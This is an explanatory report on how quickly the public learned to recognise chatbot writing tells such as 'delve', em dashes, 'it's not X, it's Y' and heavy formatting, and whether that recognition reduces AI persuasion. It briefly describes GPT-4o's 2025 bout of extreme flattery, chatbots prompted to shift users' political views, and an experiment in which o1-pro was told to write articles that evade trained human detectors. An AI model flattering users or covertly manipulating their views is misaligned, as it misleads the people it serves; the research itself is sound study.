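# Public recognition of chatbot writing habits and its effect on persuasion

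## What a chatbot tell is and how recognising it could weaken persuasion

A chatbot tell is a feature of wording, formatting or tone that readers take as a sign that a chatbot wrote the text. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the public has learned to recognise and mock many writing habits of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These habits include flattery, stock phrases, heavy formatting and hedging. Over the same years, researchers found that a short conversation with a chatbot can shift people's political attitudes. This report examines how quickly readers recognised each habit and whether recognising it made the text less persuasive.

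Suppose a resident writes to a city campaign about a planned bus lane and gets this reply (an invented one):

> Great question! The new bus lane isn't just a strip of paint — it's a lifeline. It underscores our city's commitment to vibrant, connected and resilient neighbourhoods. Challenges remain, but together we can build a brighter future for everyone.

A practised reader notices the compliment first. It is a mild case of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. The contrast between a strip of paint and a lifeline is *negative parallelism*, the construction "it's not X, it's Y" and its variants. "Underscores", "vibrant" and "commitment to" all appear on the word lists in Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, which volunteer editors keep to help them find undisclosed chatbot text. The adjectives come in a set of three, and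 the last sentence is vaguely cheerful. The reply also leaves out where the lane runs, what it costs and whom it delays.

People who are good at detecting chatbot writing look for roughly these things. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid nine people to judge whether articles were written by humans or machines and to explain each verdict in a paragraph. The five who often used chatbots for writing work were very accurate. They mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations and sentence structure in 35.9%, pointing to sets of three and to what one of them called "it's not just this, it's this".

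Sources disagree about dashes. Russell and colleagues, summing up these readers' clues, say that machine text avoids them. Wikipedia's editors, quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025), list heavy use of em dashes as a sign of a machine. Both may be right, because they compare machine text with different human writing. The human articles in the experiment came from outlets such as the New York Times and Scientific American, whose writers probably use plenty of dashes, while the editors compare models with nonprofessional writers in the same genre. Whether a habit is a tell therefore depends on what human prose the reader has in mind. The editors also warn that many of their signs turn up in ordinary editorials, blogs and fan fiction. A dense cluster of the listed words is much stronger evidence than one or two, which may be a coincidence.

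*Recognition* is a reader's correct judgement that a text came from a chatbot. *Suspicion* is the belief, right or wrong, that a chatbot wrote it. Either one is *unprompted* when nobody has asked the reader about authorship, as is normal outside experiments. An experimenter who asks "human or AI?" has already suggested that a chatbot may have written the text. The *recognition lag* of a habit is the time from the release of a model that has it to the first dated public complaint found about it. An *authorship label* explicitly tells readers whether AI or a person wrote a text.

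### Why the same habits turn up everywhere

A developer first trains a language model to predict text and then puts it through *preference training*, which rewards the model for answers that human raters, or a model imitating them, score higher. In the basic version, raters repeatedly choose between two answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the chosen ones. Slight preferences among raters can then become habits in the model. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, imitated this process with 400 recruits, most of them in Africa, because developers often hire raters in the Global South. The recruits chose between two scientific abstracts of about equal length, one of which contained many words that Meta's Llama model uses far more after preference training than before it ("nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words).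 They picked that abstract 52.4% of the time. This result makes preference training a likely source of the habits but doesn't rule out others, because the preference was slight, the study covered only one small model and only English, and the two versions of Llama also differ in other training.

Developers serve the same model to all their users, so those users see the same writing habits. ChatGPT had reached 800 million weekly users by the time the Reuters Institute published *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. Each model also seems to have a single style. In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka compared short texts on diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini using the Delta method, which turns the frequencies of common words into a distance between texts. A smaller distance means that the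 texts are more likely to share an author. A random tenth of ChatGPT's texts lay 0.92 from the whole ChatGPT set and 1.49 from the Gemini set. A tenth of Gemini's lay 0.84 from its own set and 1.45 from ChatGPT's. Each sample was drawn from the set it matched, which probably helps the match a little, but the gap is wide. A large group of human authors would have thousands of styles, while people who read a lot of chatbot text see the same few repeatedly, which is a good way to learn them. What they learn may also apply, at least in part, to the next release in the same *model family*, meaning the successive models of one developer, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini.

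### From a habit to a discount

A tell can make a message less persuasive only if the reader has seen the habit often enough to learn it, notices it in the message, attributes the message to a chatbot, and then discounts its argument.

The usual theory of that last step comes from consumer research. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, criticised earlier theories for ignoring what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. In their model, the target of a message holds beliefs about the tactics used by the agent who makes it. The textbook notes *Persuasion and attitude change* list these as beliefs about which tactics agents use, how those tactics affect people's minds, how well they work and whether they are fair. A shopper with this knowledge reads "only two left in stock" as a sales tactic, while a shopper without it reads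 the same words as a fact about the warehouse. Coping includes more than resisting, because the first shopper's response depends on her own goals. She may leave, haggle, or buy the item anyway because she already wanted it. Friestad and Wright also apply the model to separate judgements of the product and the marketer. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, say the model has grown in importance over three decades, well beyond consumer psychology.

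If people gain this knowledge through experience, a tactic should work less well as it becomes common. Shoppers treat the first "only two left" banner they see as information, but most ignore the five-hundredth. Chatbots should speed this up, since one model can repeat the same tactic to a large part of the public within months.

The analogy is imperfect, though, because flattery is a persuasion tactic and some chatbot tells are not. Negative parallelism is perhaps partly a tactic, and Wikipedia's editors compare the models' use of dashes to punched-up sales writing. But nobody uses "delve" to win anyone over. Such a word can only identify the source, and under the persuasion knowledge model, a reader who has identified the source has no reason to resist until she also infers a motive.

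The earlier steps can also fail. People who seldom read chatbot text get little practice at spotting it, and the tells change over time. Use of "delve" dropped sharply in 2025, and Wikipedia's editors now keep a separate word list for each generation of GPT. Practice on one model may not carry over to another. One of the five strong readers in the experiment by Russell and colleagues relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude. In the test with Claude's articles, this reader caught 80% of the machine texts, down from 96.7% in the test with GPT-4o's, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones.

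Noticing a chatbot tell takes attention. *Persuasion and attitude change* cites Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that people's inferences about a persuader's motive depend on how readily the idea of a motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. Someone skimming email may have neither. Readers without practice also look for the wrong things. The four weaker annotators took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine. They were confident in their judgments but did little better than guessing.

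Readers can also mistake human writing for a chatbot's, because people now write and talk like chatbots themselves. The Reuters Institute describes research led by Hiromu Yakura that found that words ChatGPT uses often became more common in conversational podcasts after its release. It also quotes Alex Mahadevan, a media literacy educator who has always used em dashes and now worries each time that someone will take him for a machine. Even the strong readers made this mistake at times, and 31% of their explanations for it mentioned vocabulary, typically because a human author had used a word like "delve" or "crucial". A reader who wrongly suspects a chatbot may discount a human's argument just as heavily, so the effect on persuasion depends on suspicion rather than correct recognition.

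People may recognise a chatbot and still not discount what it says. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among participants who saw no label, and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same notice plus the bot's purpose and its actual instructions. In every group, including the unlabelled one, 98–99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI.

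### A simple account of the loss

The fame of a tell and the harm it does to a message are separate quantities, and a formula helps to keep them apart. It is this reference's own bookkeeping and comes from no study:

E = E₀ × (1 − s × d)

*Attitude change* is how much a person's stated position shifts after reading a message, compared with a control group. E₀ is the average attitude change if no reader suspects a chatbot, s is the share of readers who do suspect one, and d is the proportion of the effect that suspicion removes among them. Unsuspecting readers, a share of 1 − s, move by E₀ on average, while suspicious readers move by E₀ × (1 − d). Averaging the two groups, weighted by their shares, gives E, the average attitude change across all readers.

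Suppose a message shifts opinion by 10 points when no reader suspects a chatbot wrote it (E₀ = 10), and suspicion halves that effect (d = 0.5). While the habit is obscure and one reader in twenty suspects (s = 0.05), the average effect E is 9.75 points, a loss that few experiments could detect. Once the habit is famous and six readers in ten suspect (s = 0.6), E falls to 7. If d is 0, E stays at 10 however many readers recognise the habit. Public mockery of the habit is evidence about s but not about d, which could also be negative if some readers found a machine more credible than a campaigner.

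The UK experiment shows how hard d is to measure. The fall from about 13 points to 6.3 looks like a d of 0.5, but that is the discount for a disclosed purpose. For authorship the experiment gives no estimate, because nearly everybody knew about the machine with or without the notice. The notice hardly changed s, so the 12.6 points in the unlabelled group may already include whatever discount people apply to chatbots. (They are also raw before-and-after shifts, since every group had the conversation.)

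The formula assumes that suspicious readers are a random sample, which they almost certainly aren't. Suppose the 60% who suspect are wary people whom the message would have moved by only 6 points even without suspicion, while the other 40% move by 16. The average without suspicion is still 10. If suspicion halves the effect on the wary group, they move by 3, and E is 8.2, but the formula gives 7. A researcher who compared the two groups, 3 points against 16, would also put d at about 0.8 when its true value is 0.5. Only an experiment that randomly assigns which readers are made suspicious avoids this problem.

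A tell may also lead readers to think that the sender made little effort. The resident with the bus-lane reply might conclude that the campaign couldn't be bothered to answer her properly, and she could think the same of a careless reply written by a human press officer. Tells could then weaken persuasion even among readers who never suspect a chatbot, and some of what looks like distrust of machines would be irritation at carelessness.

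### Four outcomes that can come apart

Liking the prose, trusting its author, believing its content and changing one's attitude are separate outcomes, but people arguing about chatbot style often conflate them. The resident could dislike the word "lifeline", think less of the campaign, accept that bus lanes speed up buses, and still become slightly more in favour of this bus lane. She could also enjoy the reply and stay opposed.

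Juzek and Ward asked participants to choose between paired abstracts, which measures something close to liking. The results hint that people may like a word less once it is widely known as a chatbot tell. When the abstract with more chatbot-associated words contained "nuanced", participants preferred it only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% for the other pairs. That comparison was unplanned, and it doesn't show whether anyone believed the abstracts.

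The *trust penalty* is the fall in ratings of a text or its author when readers believe that AI had a part in it. It can differ from the loss of attitude change. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked politics with a model instructed to shift their views. Some first read a warning that such models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut attitude change by about 48%, but trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100, too little to distinguish from no change.

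In the UK experiment, disclosing the bot's purpose cut the attitude shift by a similar proportion, but it also lowered ratings. Compared with participants who saw only the AI notice, those told the purpose rated the chatbot 5 points colder, called the conversation more manipulative and found the campaign's methods less acceptable. The two results are compatible because one team asked about generative AI in general and the other about a particular chatbot and its sponsor. Orchinik and Rand caution that their warning might have a different effect where a chatbot argues about facts, as in conversations about conspiracy theories, than it had on contested political issues with decent arguments on both sides.

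## How soon after release each habit was noticed

Readers complained about some chatbot habits within days and about others only after more than a year. Each lag below is the time from the release of the model in which a habit became common to the first dated public complaint found. A separate date marks wide mockery, when people writing in public could treat the habit as a familiar joke. Only unprompted complaints count, so remarks from Russell and colleagues' paid readers are excluded.

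The measured lags can be too long or too short. They are too long if the search missed an earlier complaint, perhaps in a deleted post, a podcast or a language that nobody searched. Such a complaint could only shorten the lag, so the measured figure is an upper bound if the starting date is right. But the starting date may be too late, because people tend to blame the model they are using for a habit that may be older than that model. Suppose users complain in July about a model released in May, but its predecessor already had the habit in January. The measured lag is two months and the true lag is six. If someone also complained in March and the search missed it, the true lag is two months and the errors happen to cancel.

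| Habit | Starting point | First dated complaint found | Lag | Wide mockery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme flattery | GPT-4o update, 25 April 2025 | Late April 2025 | Days | Late April 2025 |
| "As an AI language model" | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Early 2023 | One to four months | 2023 |
| "Goblin" and "gremlin" | GPT-5.1, November 2025 | About March 2026 (OpenAI's staff: November 2025) | About four months | By mid-2026 |
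| Em dash | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 2025, by 15 July at the latest | Up to 14 months | 2025 |
| Negative parallelism | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 15 July 2025 | Up to 14 months | Mid-2025 |
| "Delve" and related words | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | March 2024 | About 15 months | April 2024 |
| Lists, bold type and emoji | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 15 July 2025 | Up to 31 months | No clear date |

For the em dash and negative parallelism, the delay is counted from the release of GPT-4o, because that model was behind ChatGPT from May 2024 to August 2025, when the complaints appeared. According to Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, GPT-4o's prose also differed more from human writing than that of other models of the time, which makes it a plausible source of both habits. Earlier GPT models may have had them too, though, in which case the true starting dates are earlier.

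### "As an AI language model"

The first writing habit to become famous was the disclaimer "As an AI language model." The original ChatGPT often began with it when a user asked for an opinion or a prediction, then explained why it couldn't comply. Users were complaining about this by early 2023, which could be one to about four months after release.

Anyone can recognize the disclaimer "as an AI language model" because it identifies the text as a chatbot's, whereas "delve" is only a clue. People have no reason to write the disclaimer themselves except as a joke. Those who pasted chatbot answers into reviews or posts without reading them sometimes left it in, and anyone could then find it with a search. It also annoyed chatbot users because it usually came with a refusal. Someone who got the same refusal five times in an afternoon would learn the phrase and have a good reason to complain about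 it.

### "Delve" and its relatives

"Delve" took much longer to be noticed, although ChatGPT seems to have overused it from the start. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) describes an earlier comparison by Juzek and Ward of 9,953 abstracts written by GPT-3.5, the first model behind ChatGPT, with 10,000 written by humans. GPT-3.5 used 21 words significantly more often, including "delve", "underscore" and "intricate". The lag is therefore about 15 months, counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Wikipedia's editors put "delve" on their list for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and counting from that release would make the lag about 12 months.

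The complaints came in March and April 2024, from researchers and social media users. Liang and colleagues published a study of peer reviews in March and one of scientific papers in April. According to Kousha and Thelwall's summary, the study of papers found AI-modified content in 17.5% of computer science preprints and 6.3% of papers in Nature journals, using words such as "realm", "intricate", "showcasing" and "pivotal". They also summarise Gray (2024), who found words of this kind in just over 1% of papers from 2023, or about 60,000. Kousha and Thelwall cite neither Liang and colleagues nor Gray for "delve", which social media users made famous.

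Kousha and Thelwall's counts help to explain the delay. They searched six scholarly databases for 12 suspect words in publications from 2015 to 2024. In Dimensions, which includes some full text, the share of publications containing a form of "delve" rose from 0.46% in 2022 to 4.3% in 2024. In almost all the databases, use of the words rose slightly in 2023 and much more in 2024. Papers take months to get from a draft into a journal, so text that scientists polished with ChatGPT in 2023 probably reached most of its readers in 2024. OpenAlex, the one database where the words rose in 2023 instead, fits this explanation because it may date many papers by their preprints. On this reading, people complained about "delve" in papers nearly as soon as it became common there. People who used ChatGPT themselves had presumably been reading the word since 2022 without complaining about it publicly.

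"Delve" became famous although "underscore" was far more common, appearing in about 11% of Dimensions publications in 2024. But "delve" grew faster. Its share in Scopus titles, abstracts and keywords rose by 1,582% between 2022 and 2024, compared with 1,046% for "underscore". Readers are probably more likely to notice a word they had hardly ever met before than a familiar word that has become more frequent.

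A steeper rise also makes a word a better clue to chatbot use. If authors had kept using "delve" at the 2022 rate, about nine in ten of the Dimensions publications that contained it in 2024 would not have contained it. The same calculation gives about eight in ten for "underscore" in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, where the share of papers containing it rose from 3.6% to about 20%. These figures are not shares of machine-written papers, because Kousha and Thelwall can't separate text that a chatbot generated from text that it edited, or from the work of authors who picked up the words themselves. Yakura's podcast findings suggest that people do pick up such words, but Juzek, whose students found similar rises, told the Reuters Institute that their cause is hard to prove.

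The words also began to appear together. Across full papers in PubMed Central, the correlation between the use of "underscore" and "pivotal" rose from almost zero (0.032) in 2022 to 0.449 in 2024. A reader who had learned one word from a complaint would soon see the others in the same text.

### The "ChatGPT hyphen"

The em dash became notorious in 2025. Steber, in *Gen Z Has Figured Out A Dead Giveaway That You're Using ChatGPT*, describes a post full of em dashes that announced the clothing brand PrettyLittleThing's rebrand. The top comment said it was insane to include "the ChatGPT hyphen". The hosts of the podcast LuxeGen discussed the comment and advised brands to remove the dashes before posting. Someone on X was then amazed that young people were using the term seriously.

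The earliest firm date is 15 July 2025, when Ace Linguist's *The Stylistics of ChatGPT* (2025), a post on a language blog, listed em dashes among the flourishes that nearly every long-term user had noticed. Since the habit was already so widely noticed, the first complaints probably came some months earlier, and 14 months after release is a generous upper limit.

The podcast's hosts had a more precise rule than most of the people they inspired. One of them said that a dash with no space on either side felt typical of ChatGPT, whereas Associated Press style puts spaces around it. Steber tested this by asking ChatGPT to announce an invented rebrand. The announcement contained no em dashes. When she asked for a version with them, ChatGPT left out the spaces. One trial proves little, but it suggests that by then ChatGPT used em dashes less consistently than people believed.

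Writers objected almost at once. A columnist at VICE saw an Instagram comment that called em dashes "a dead giveaway" and was angry enough to write an article about it, with two em dashes in its first sentence. Erik Gfesser, whose own writing AI detectors have wrongly flagged, told her that many accusers had rarely seen the mark before chatbots made it common. He often sees it in literature and in The New Yorker. If he's right, most of the accusations came from people who read social media captions rather than magazines. The name also suggests this, since people who already knew the em dash would have been less likely to call it a hyphen. By October 2025, Wikipedia's editors were reassuring people that "No one is taking your em-dashes away" in the guide that FlowingData quoted.

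### "It's not X, it's Y"

The first firm date for negative parallelism comes from the same July 2025 blog post, in which Ace Linguist called it one of ChatGPT's most revealing and annoying tics. When the blogger requested an essay on kindness, ChatGPT used the construction right away, with an em dash in the middle. The blogger also told it to stop because "everyone is making fun of you". ChatGPT admitted the habit, then wrote three sentences in a row of the form "you want this, not that". Here too, the post that dates the complaint also reports general mockery, so someone almost certainly complained earlier.

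The construction began to spread beyond people's own chats and into corporate documents in 2024. The financial magazine Barron's searched a library of press releases, regulatory filings and transcripts from large American companies for variants of "it's not just a ___, it's a ___". The Decoder's *Corporate America's favorite ChatGPT phrase doubled twice since 2024* gives the yearly totals as about 46 documents in 2022, 49 in 2023, 100 in 2024 and 208 in 2025. The total therefore barely rose in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. These are raw counts, so growth in the library could explain part of the later rise, but it is very unlikely to explain a fourfold increase.

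*Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* (Liebergall, 2026) quotes examples from Citizens Financial Group and the chip-design firm Synopsys, which both told Barron's that their communications teams use AI assistance. Schwab, which Barron's had also flagged, said its sentence was "100% human-generated". Nobody can check that claim from the wording, and the 46 documents from 2022 show that companies could write this way without AI.

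The second doubling came in the year when people were already mocking the construction. Either the companies' writers didn't know about the mockery, or they assumed their readers didn't. Public mockery evidently doesn't reach everyone who publishes chatbot text within a year.

A year after the blog post, the joke reached The Atlantic. In *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious*, Oremus (2026) wrote that other tells had come and gone while this one showed no signs of abating. He reports an estimate by Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI text, that "not just X but Y" sentences are three times as common in AI writing as in human writing. Similar sentences long predate chatbots, including Brutus's "Not that I loved Caesar less, but that I loved Rome more" in Shakespeare and the 1990s frozen-pizza slogan "It's not delivery. It's DiGiorno."

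Before ChatGPT the construction had no agreed name. Oremus lists "antithesis" and "metalinguistic negation", which each cover only some of its forms, and "contrastive phrasing", a term used by a product manager at OpenAI. People accused each other of using AI even without an agreed name for the pattern. A similar pattern, "No bag, no things, no armor, just me", contributed to accusations that the horror novel *Shy Girl* was written with AI. Its publisher withdrew the novel in 2026. The author denied having used AI to write it.

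### Lists, bold type and emoji

Nobody can confidently date the complaints about formatting. Ace Linguist mentions ChatGPT's habit of turning information into lists, sometimes with an emoji before each heading, but treats it as something the blog's readers already knew. The limit of 31 months assumes that the habit arrived with the first ChatGPT, which is a fair assumption for lists but doubtful for emoji.

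Formatting may go unnoticed at first because people first see it in a chat window, where headings and bullet points seem to be part of the product's design and often help. It becomes conspicuous when someone pastes the answer elsewhere. Chatbots write bold type and headings in Markdown, a simple code made of asterisks and hash signs. Wikipedia uses a different code, so a pasted answer can leave stray symbols throughout an article. On Wikipedia's advice page in October 2026, Markdown came first in the editors' list of the most common signs in new AI text, not counting a few unmistakable ones.

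### Flattery and goblins

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o drew complaints about extreme flattery within days, the shortest lag in the table. Milder flattery predated the update, and people quickly noticed the sudden increase.

OpenAI's staff noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins before users did, according to the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to check its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. Users noticed the habit only with GPT-5.4, around March 2026.

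OpenAI's staff noticed ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins within weeks, and the public noticed after about four months. The staff could count words across everybody's conversations, while each user saw only their own. Most users also saw few mentions of goblins. OpenAI found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions. By those figures, goblins were about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in the rest of ChatGPT's.

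The starting date may also be wrong. In July 2025, four months before GPT-5.1, Ace Linguist remarked that ChatGPT in casual mode loved the word "gremlin" and called off-the-wall characters "chaos gremlins", and traced this to the blogging site Tumblr. If that remark counts as the first complaint, the lag for "gremlin" is minus four months. OpenAI acknowledges that the pattern may have begun before GPT-5.1. Its staff apparently noticed an old habit when it became more common, much as users did with GPT-4o's flattery.

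### From private hunch to public accusation

Wikipedia's volunteers started collecting signs of AI writing well before most of these complaints. One volunteer explained in 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* that a few editors had noticed a lot of unnatural writing with clear signs of AI. They formed a group called WikiProject AI Cleanup, which has been active since late 2023, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors*. The earliest dated press report found about the group's list of signs is *Wikipedia releases guide to spot AI-written articles* (Gülen, 2025), published on 4 September 2025. The group had therefore been looking for these habits for almost two years before the press explained them to the public.

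The list turned their hunches into something anyone could cite. Each sign comes with words to watch and dated examples from real articles. One sign is a closing section on "challenges" that ends on a vaguely hopeful note. The editors' examples of it run from December 2023 to July 2026, through several generations of models. A more recent sign is the evasive "associated with", used where a person would say that someone had worked somewhere. The editors consider some signs stronger evidence than others. Only the most objective ones can justify deleting an article quickly, and the rest are prompts to look for deeper faults. The editors also ask people not to just remove the signs, because that could make detection harder without fixing the deeper faults.

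Wikipedia's editors now list new habits quickly. By October 2026, the month after OpenAI began to release GPT-6, their advice page had a vocabulary list for the model that included "quietly", "steady" and "matters". The editors date that vocabulary from mid-2026 and call their dates approximate, so some of it may belong to earlier models. Even so, they listed it faster than "delve", which took more than a year. People who look for new habits find them sooner than people who notice them by chance, and most readers can now learn of a habit from those who look.

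By 2026, a single sentence could prompt an accusation of AI use. On 17 May, Nike posted on X about the tennis champion Jannik Sinner: "This isn't just history — it's his story in the making." A user complained that Nike had "let a GPT AI-ism through" and wondered why its marketing staff hadn't caught it. Fast Company's *The AI backlash is a danger for every brand now* reports that hundreds of people responded and that Nike did not reply to a request for comment. It treats the negative parallelism as the AI-ism. Creative Bloq's *Has the war on AI writing gone too far?* (2026), which shows the date of the complaint, states with certainty that it was the em dash.

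The complaint had mentioned neither. Readers could agree that the sentence sounded like ChatGPT but disagree about why. This can happen once people have absorbed a chatbot's general manner as well as its individual tics. Such disagreement also makes an accusation very hard to answer.

Nobody has shown that a chatbot wrote the line, so this report treats the case as one of suspicion. Fast Company found the charge "not all that convincing", and Pangram's estimate gives a rough idea of how much the sentence should have raised a reader's suspicion. Suppose a reader assumes beforehand that a chatbot writes one brand post in ten, or odds of 1 to 9. A feature three times as common in AI text triples those odds to 3 to 9, or one chance in four. The em dash might raise that somewhat, but by less than it would alone, because the two features so often appear together. On the same evidence, a reader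 who already assumed that most brands use chatbots would end up nearly certain that one wrote the line.

The Indiana Fever, an American basketball team, had a similar experience with a post that read "This team doesn't break. This team doesn't quit." One user begged the team to stop using AI for a few simple sentences and called it tacky. When Front Office Sports looked, the reply had 1,200 likes from 21,000 views, while the team's post had 689 likes from 1.2 million. The complaint got one like for every 17 or 18 views, and the original got one for roughly every 1,700. People who open the replies are more likely to be looking for an argument, so the gap overstates how many fans agreed. Even so, accusations of AI use flourish because they take only a sentence to write and can get more likes than the posts they criticize.

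### Why some lags were days and others more than a year

Four factors might explain why some of the seven habits were noticed sooner than others. People might complain sooner about a habit in their own chats than about one in other people's text. They might also complain sooner if the habit is rare in human writing, appeared abruptly, or is easy to name. The next table compares each explanation with the lags, though several of its entries are judgement calls.

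| Habit | Lag | Where people complained of it | Rare in human writing? | Abrupt arrival? | Easy name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme flattery | Days | Own chats | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disclaimer | One to four months | Own chats | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goblins | About four months | Own chats | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Em dash | Up to 14 months | Other people's text | No | Unclear | Yes, from 2025 |
| Negative parallelism | Up to 14 months | Both | No | Unclear | No |
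| "Delve" | About 15 months | Other people's text | Yes | Gradual in papers | Yes |
| Formatting | Up to 31 months | Both | No | Unclear | Yes |

How soon people noticed a habit depended a good deal on where they met it. The three fastest complaints all came from people talking to the chatbot, who saw the habit every day and knew what produced it. Journal readers had to see "delve" in many papers by different authors before suspecting a common source, and those papers took time to appear. But ChatGPT's users had also been reading its lists, and probably its "delves", for a year or more before anyone is on record as objecting. Using the chatbot directly therefore seems to help people notice a habit sooner, but it doesn't seem to be enough on its own.

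A habit's rarity in human writing or conversation predicts less well how quickly people notice it. "Delve" was very rare in mathematics papers, at 0.02% in 2022, yet people took over a year to notice it. Compliments are common in human conversation, yet people objected to GPT-4o's within days. Rarity matters more for whether people are later falsely accused of using a chatbot. Hardly anyone is falsely accused over "As an AI language model", but people who had always used the dash and the negated contrast have protested.

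An easy name doesn't predict how soon the first complaint appears either. "Delve" is its own name, but that didn't bring complaints any sooner, and people were making fun of negative parallelism before they had agreed on what to call it. A name may still help the mockery spread faster once it has begun. "Delve" became a joke within weeks of the first studies, and "the ChatGPT hyphen" was easy to repeat as it passed from a comment to a podcast to the press. People have to give an example to pass on the joke about negative parallelism.

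Abruptness fits the lags best, since the three habits with a clear jump have the three shortest. People who have used a chatbot for months can easily notice when an update changes its manner overnight, but new users have nothing to compare it with. This could be why the "delves" and bullet points of the first ChatGPT drew little comment and were taken as just the way it wrote. The disclaimer doesn't fit this pattern well, because it was also present from the start. It probably drew more comment because it got in the way. People have more reason to complain about a nuisance than about an oddity, and GPT-4o's flattery was a nuisance too.

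Seven cases can suggest a pattern, but they are too few to establish a general rule. A factor that picks out three of the seven habits at random has a 1 in 35 chance of picking exactly the three fast ones. With four factors to try, there is about an 11% chance that at least one fits perfectly by luck. Anyone who fills in the table also already knows the lags, which makes a good fit easier to find.

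The cases also aren't independent. People who had learned to look for "delve" in 2024 were more ready to look for other habits in 2025. The dates for negative parallelism and formatting, and the latest possible date for the em dash, all come from one blog post of July 2025, so an earlier complaint covering all three would shorten three of the four long lags.

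## How often readers recognise chatbot prose, asked and unasked

A public complaint shows that one reader noticed a habit, but not how many others would have. Researchers have studied this by asking readers who wrote a text, and by looking for signs of suspicion in readers who weren't asked. A few practised readers are almost never wrong when asked, while most people who aren't asked about a text seem not to consider that a chatbot might have written it.

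### Readers who are asked

The earliest studies suggested that people couldn't tell AI text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarises two of them. In 2021, Clark and colleagues found that untrained readers could not distinguish text by GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from human writing. Training raised their accuracy only to about 55%. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues reported six experiments in which about 4,600 people judged whether AI had written self-presentations like those in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings. They were right 50–52% of the time, which is close to chance.

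Many participants relied on the same rules of thumb instead of guessing at random. These rules, such as treating contractions as a sign of a human writer, misled them. A reader who applies a rule unrelated to authorship is right about as often as one who guesses, but feels much surer of the answer.

Both teams used models older than ChatGPT, so their readers had had little chance to learn how chatbots write. But not everyone had become a good judge after two years of ChatGPT. Porter and Machery (2024) found that readers correctly identified poems as human or AI only 46.6% of the time.

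Readers who regularly worked with chatbot text did far better. Russell and colleagues tested readers on 300 English nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines. Chatbots wrote the other half, each from the title, subtitle, length and publication of one of the human articles. The team first hired five freelancers, four of whom never used chatbots or used them only for things other than writing. The fifth edited chatbot text every day and got almost everything right. The team then recruited four more people with backgrounds like the fifth's, and they did about as well.

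On the first 60 articles, the five practised readers caught 92.7% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. The other four caught 56.7% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, but were nearly as confident, at 4.03 on a five-point scale compared with 4.39 for the practised readers.

The practised readers then judged four more batches, which the team meant to be harder. One came from Claude, another from GPT-4o with a round of paraphrasing, and a third from o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model of a kind that none of the five had met before. For the last batch, the researchers paid the readers $45 each to list the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would get past someone using it. The majority vote of the five was wrong on one article out of 300, which came from o1-pro without the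 guidebook. Of the automatic detectors the team tried, only Pangram's did as well.

A majority vote is more accurate than a typical member of the group, but someone reading an email alone has only their own judgment. Averaged over the five batches, a single practised reader was right about 91% of the time. Voting helps when readers make different mistakes. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 99.1% of the time.

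These five looked for different things. They mentioned vocabulary and sentence patterns most, but 24.8% of their explanations concerned grammar and punctuation, 23.7% originality and 22.3% quotations. One reader noticed the names that chatbots give to invented people. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Another checked whether the quotations sounded like speech. Several pointed out that human journalists keep writing "says", while chatbots vary it with "notes" and "explains". The guidebook removed some of these clues, but the articles written with it still used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than human journalists do.

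One of the five readers caught every article by Claude, but in the later batches caught only 16.7% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the 30 written with the guidebook. This reader treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, much as Jakesch's participants had, and o1-pro used plenty of both. The reader got no feedback, so may never have noticed the change.

Practice with chatbots made no clear difference in a larger study. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested 254 native speakers of Czech, most of them young and university-educated. The researchers gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of a human text and told it to continue in the same style. Participants saw 17 pairs of extracts of about 100 words each, one from GPT-4o's continuation and one from the human's, and had to pick the human one. Those who learned after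 every pair whether they were right averaged 65.1% correct, while those who learned their results only at the end averaged 55.4%.

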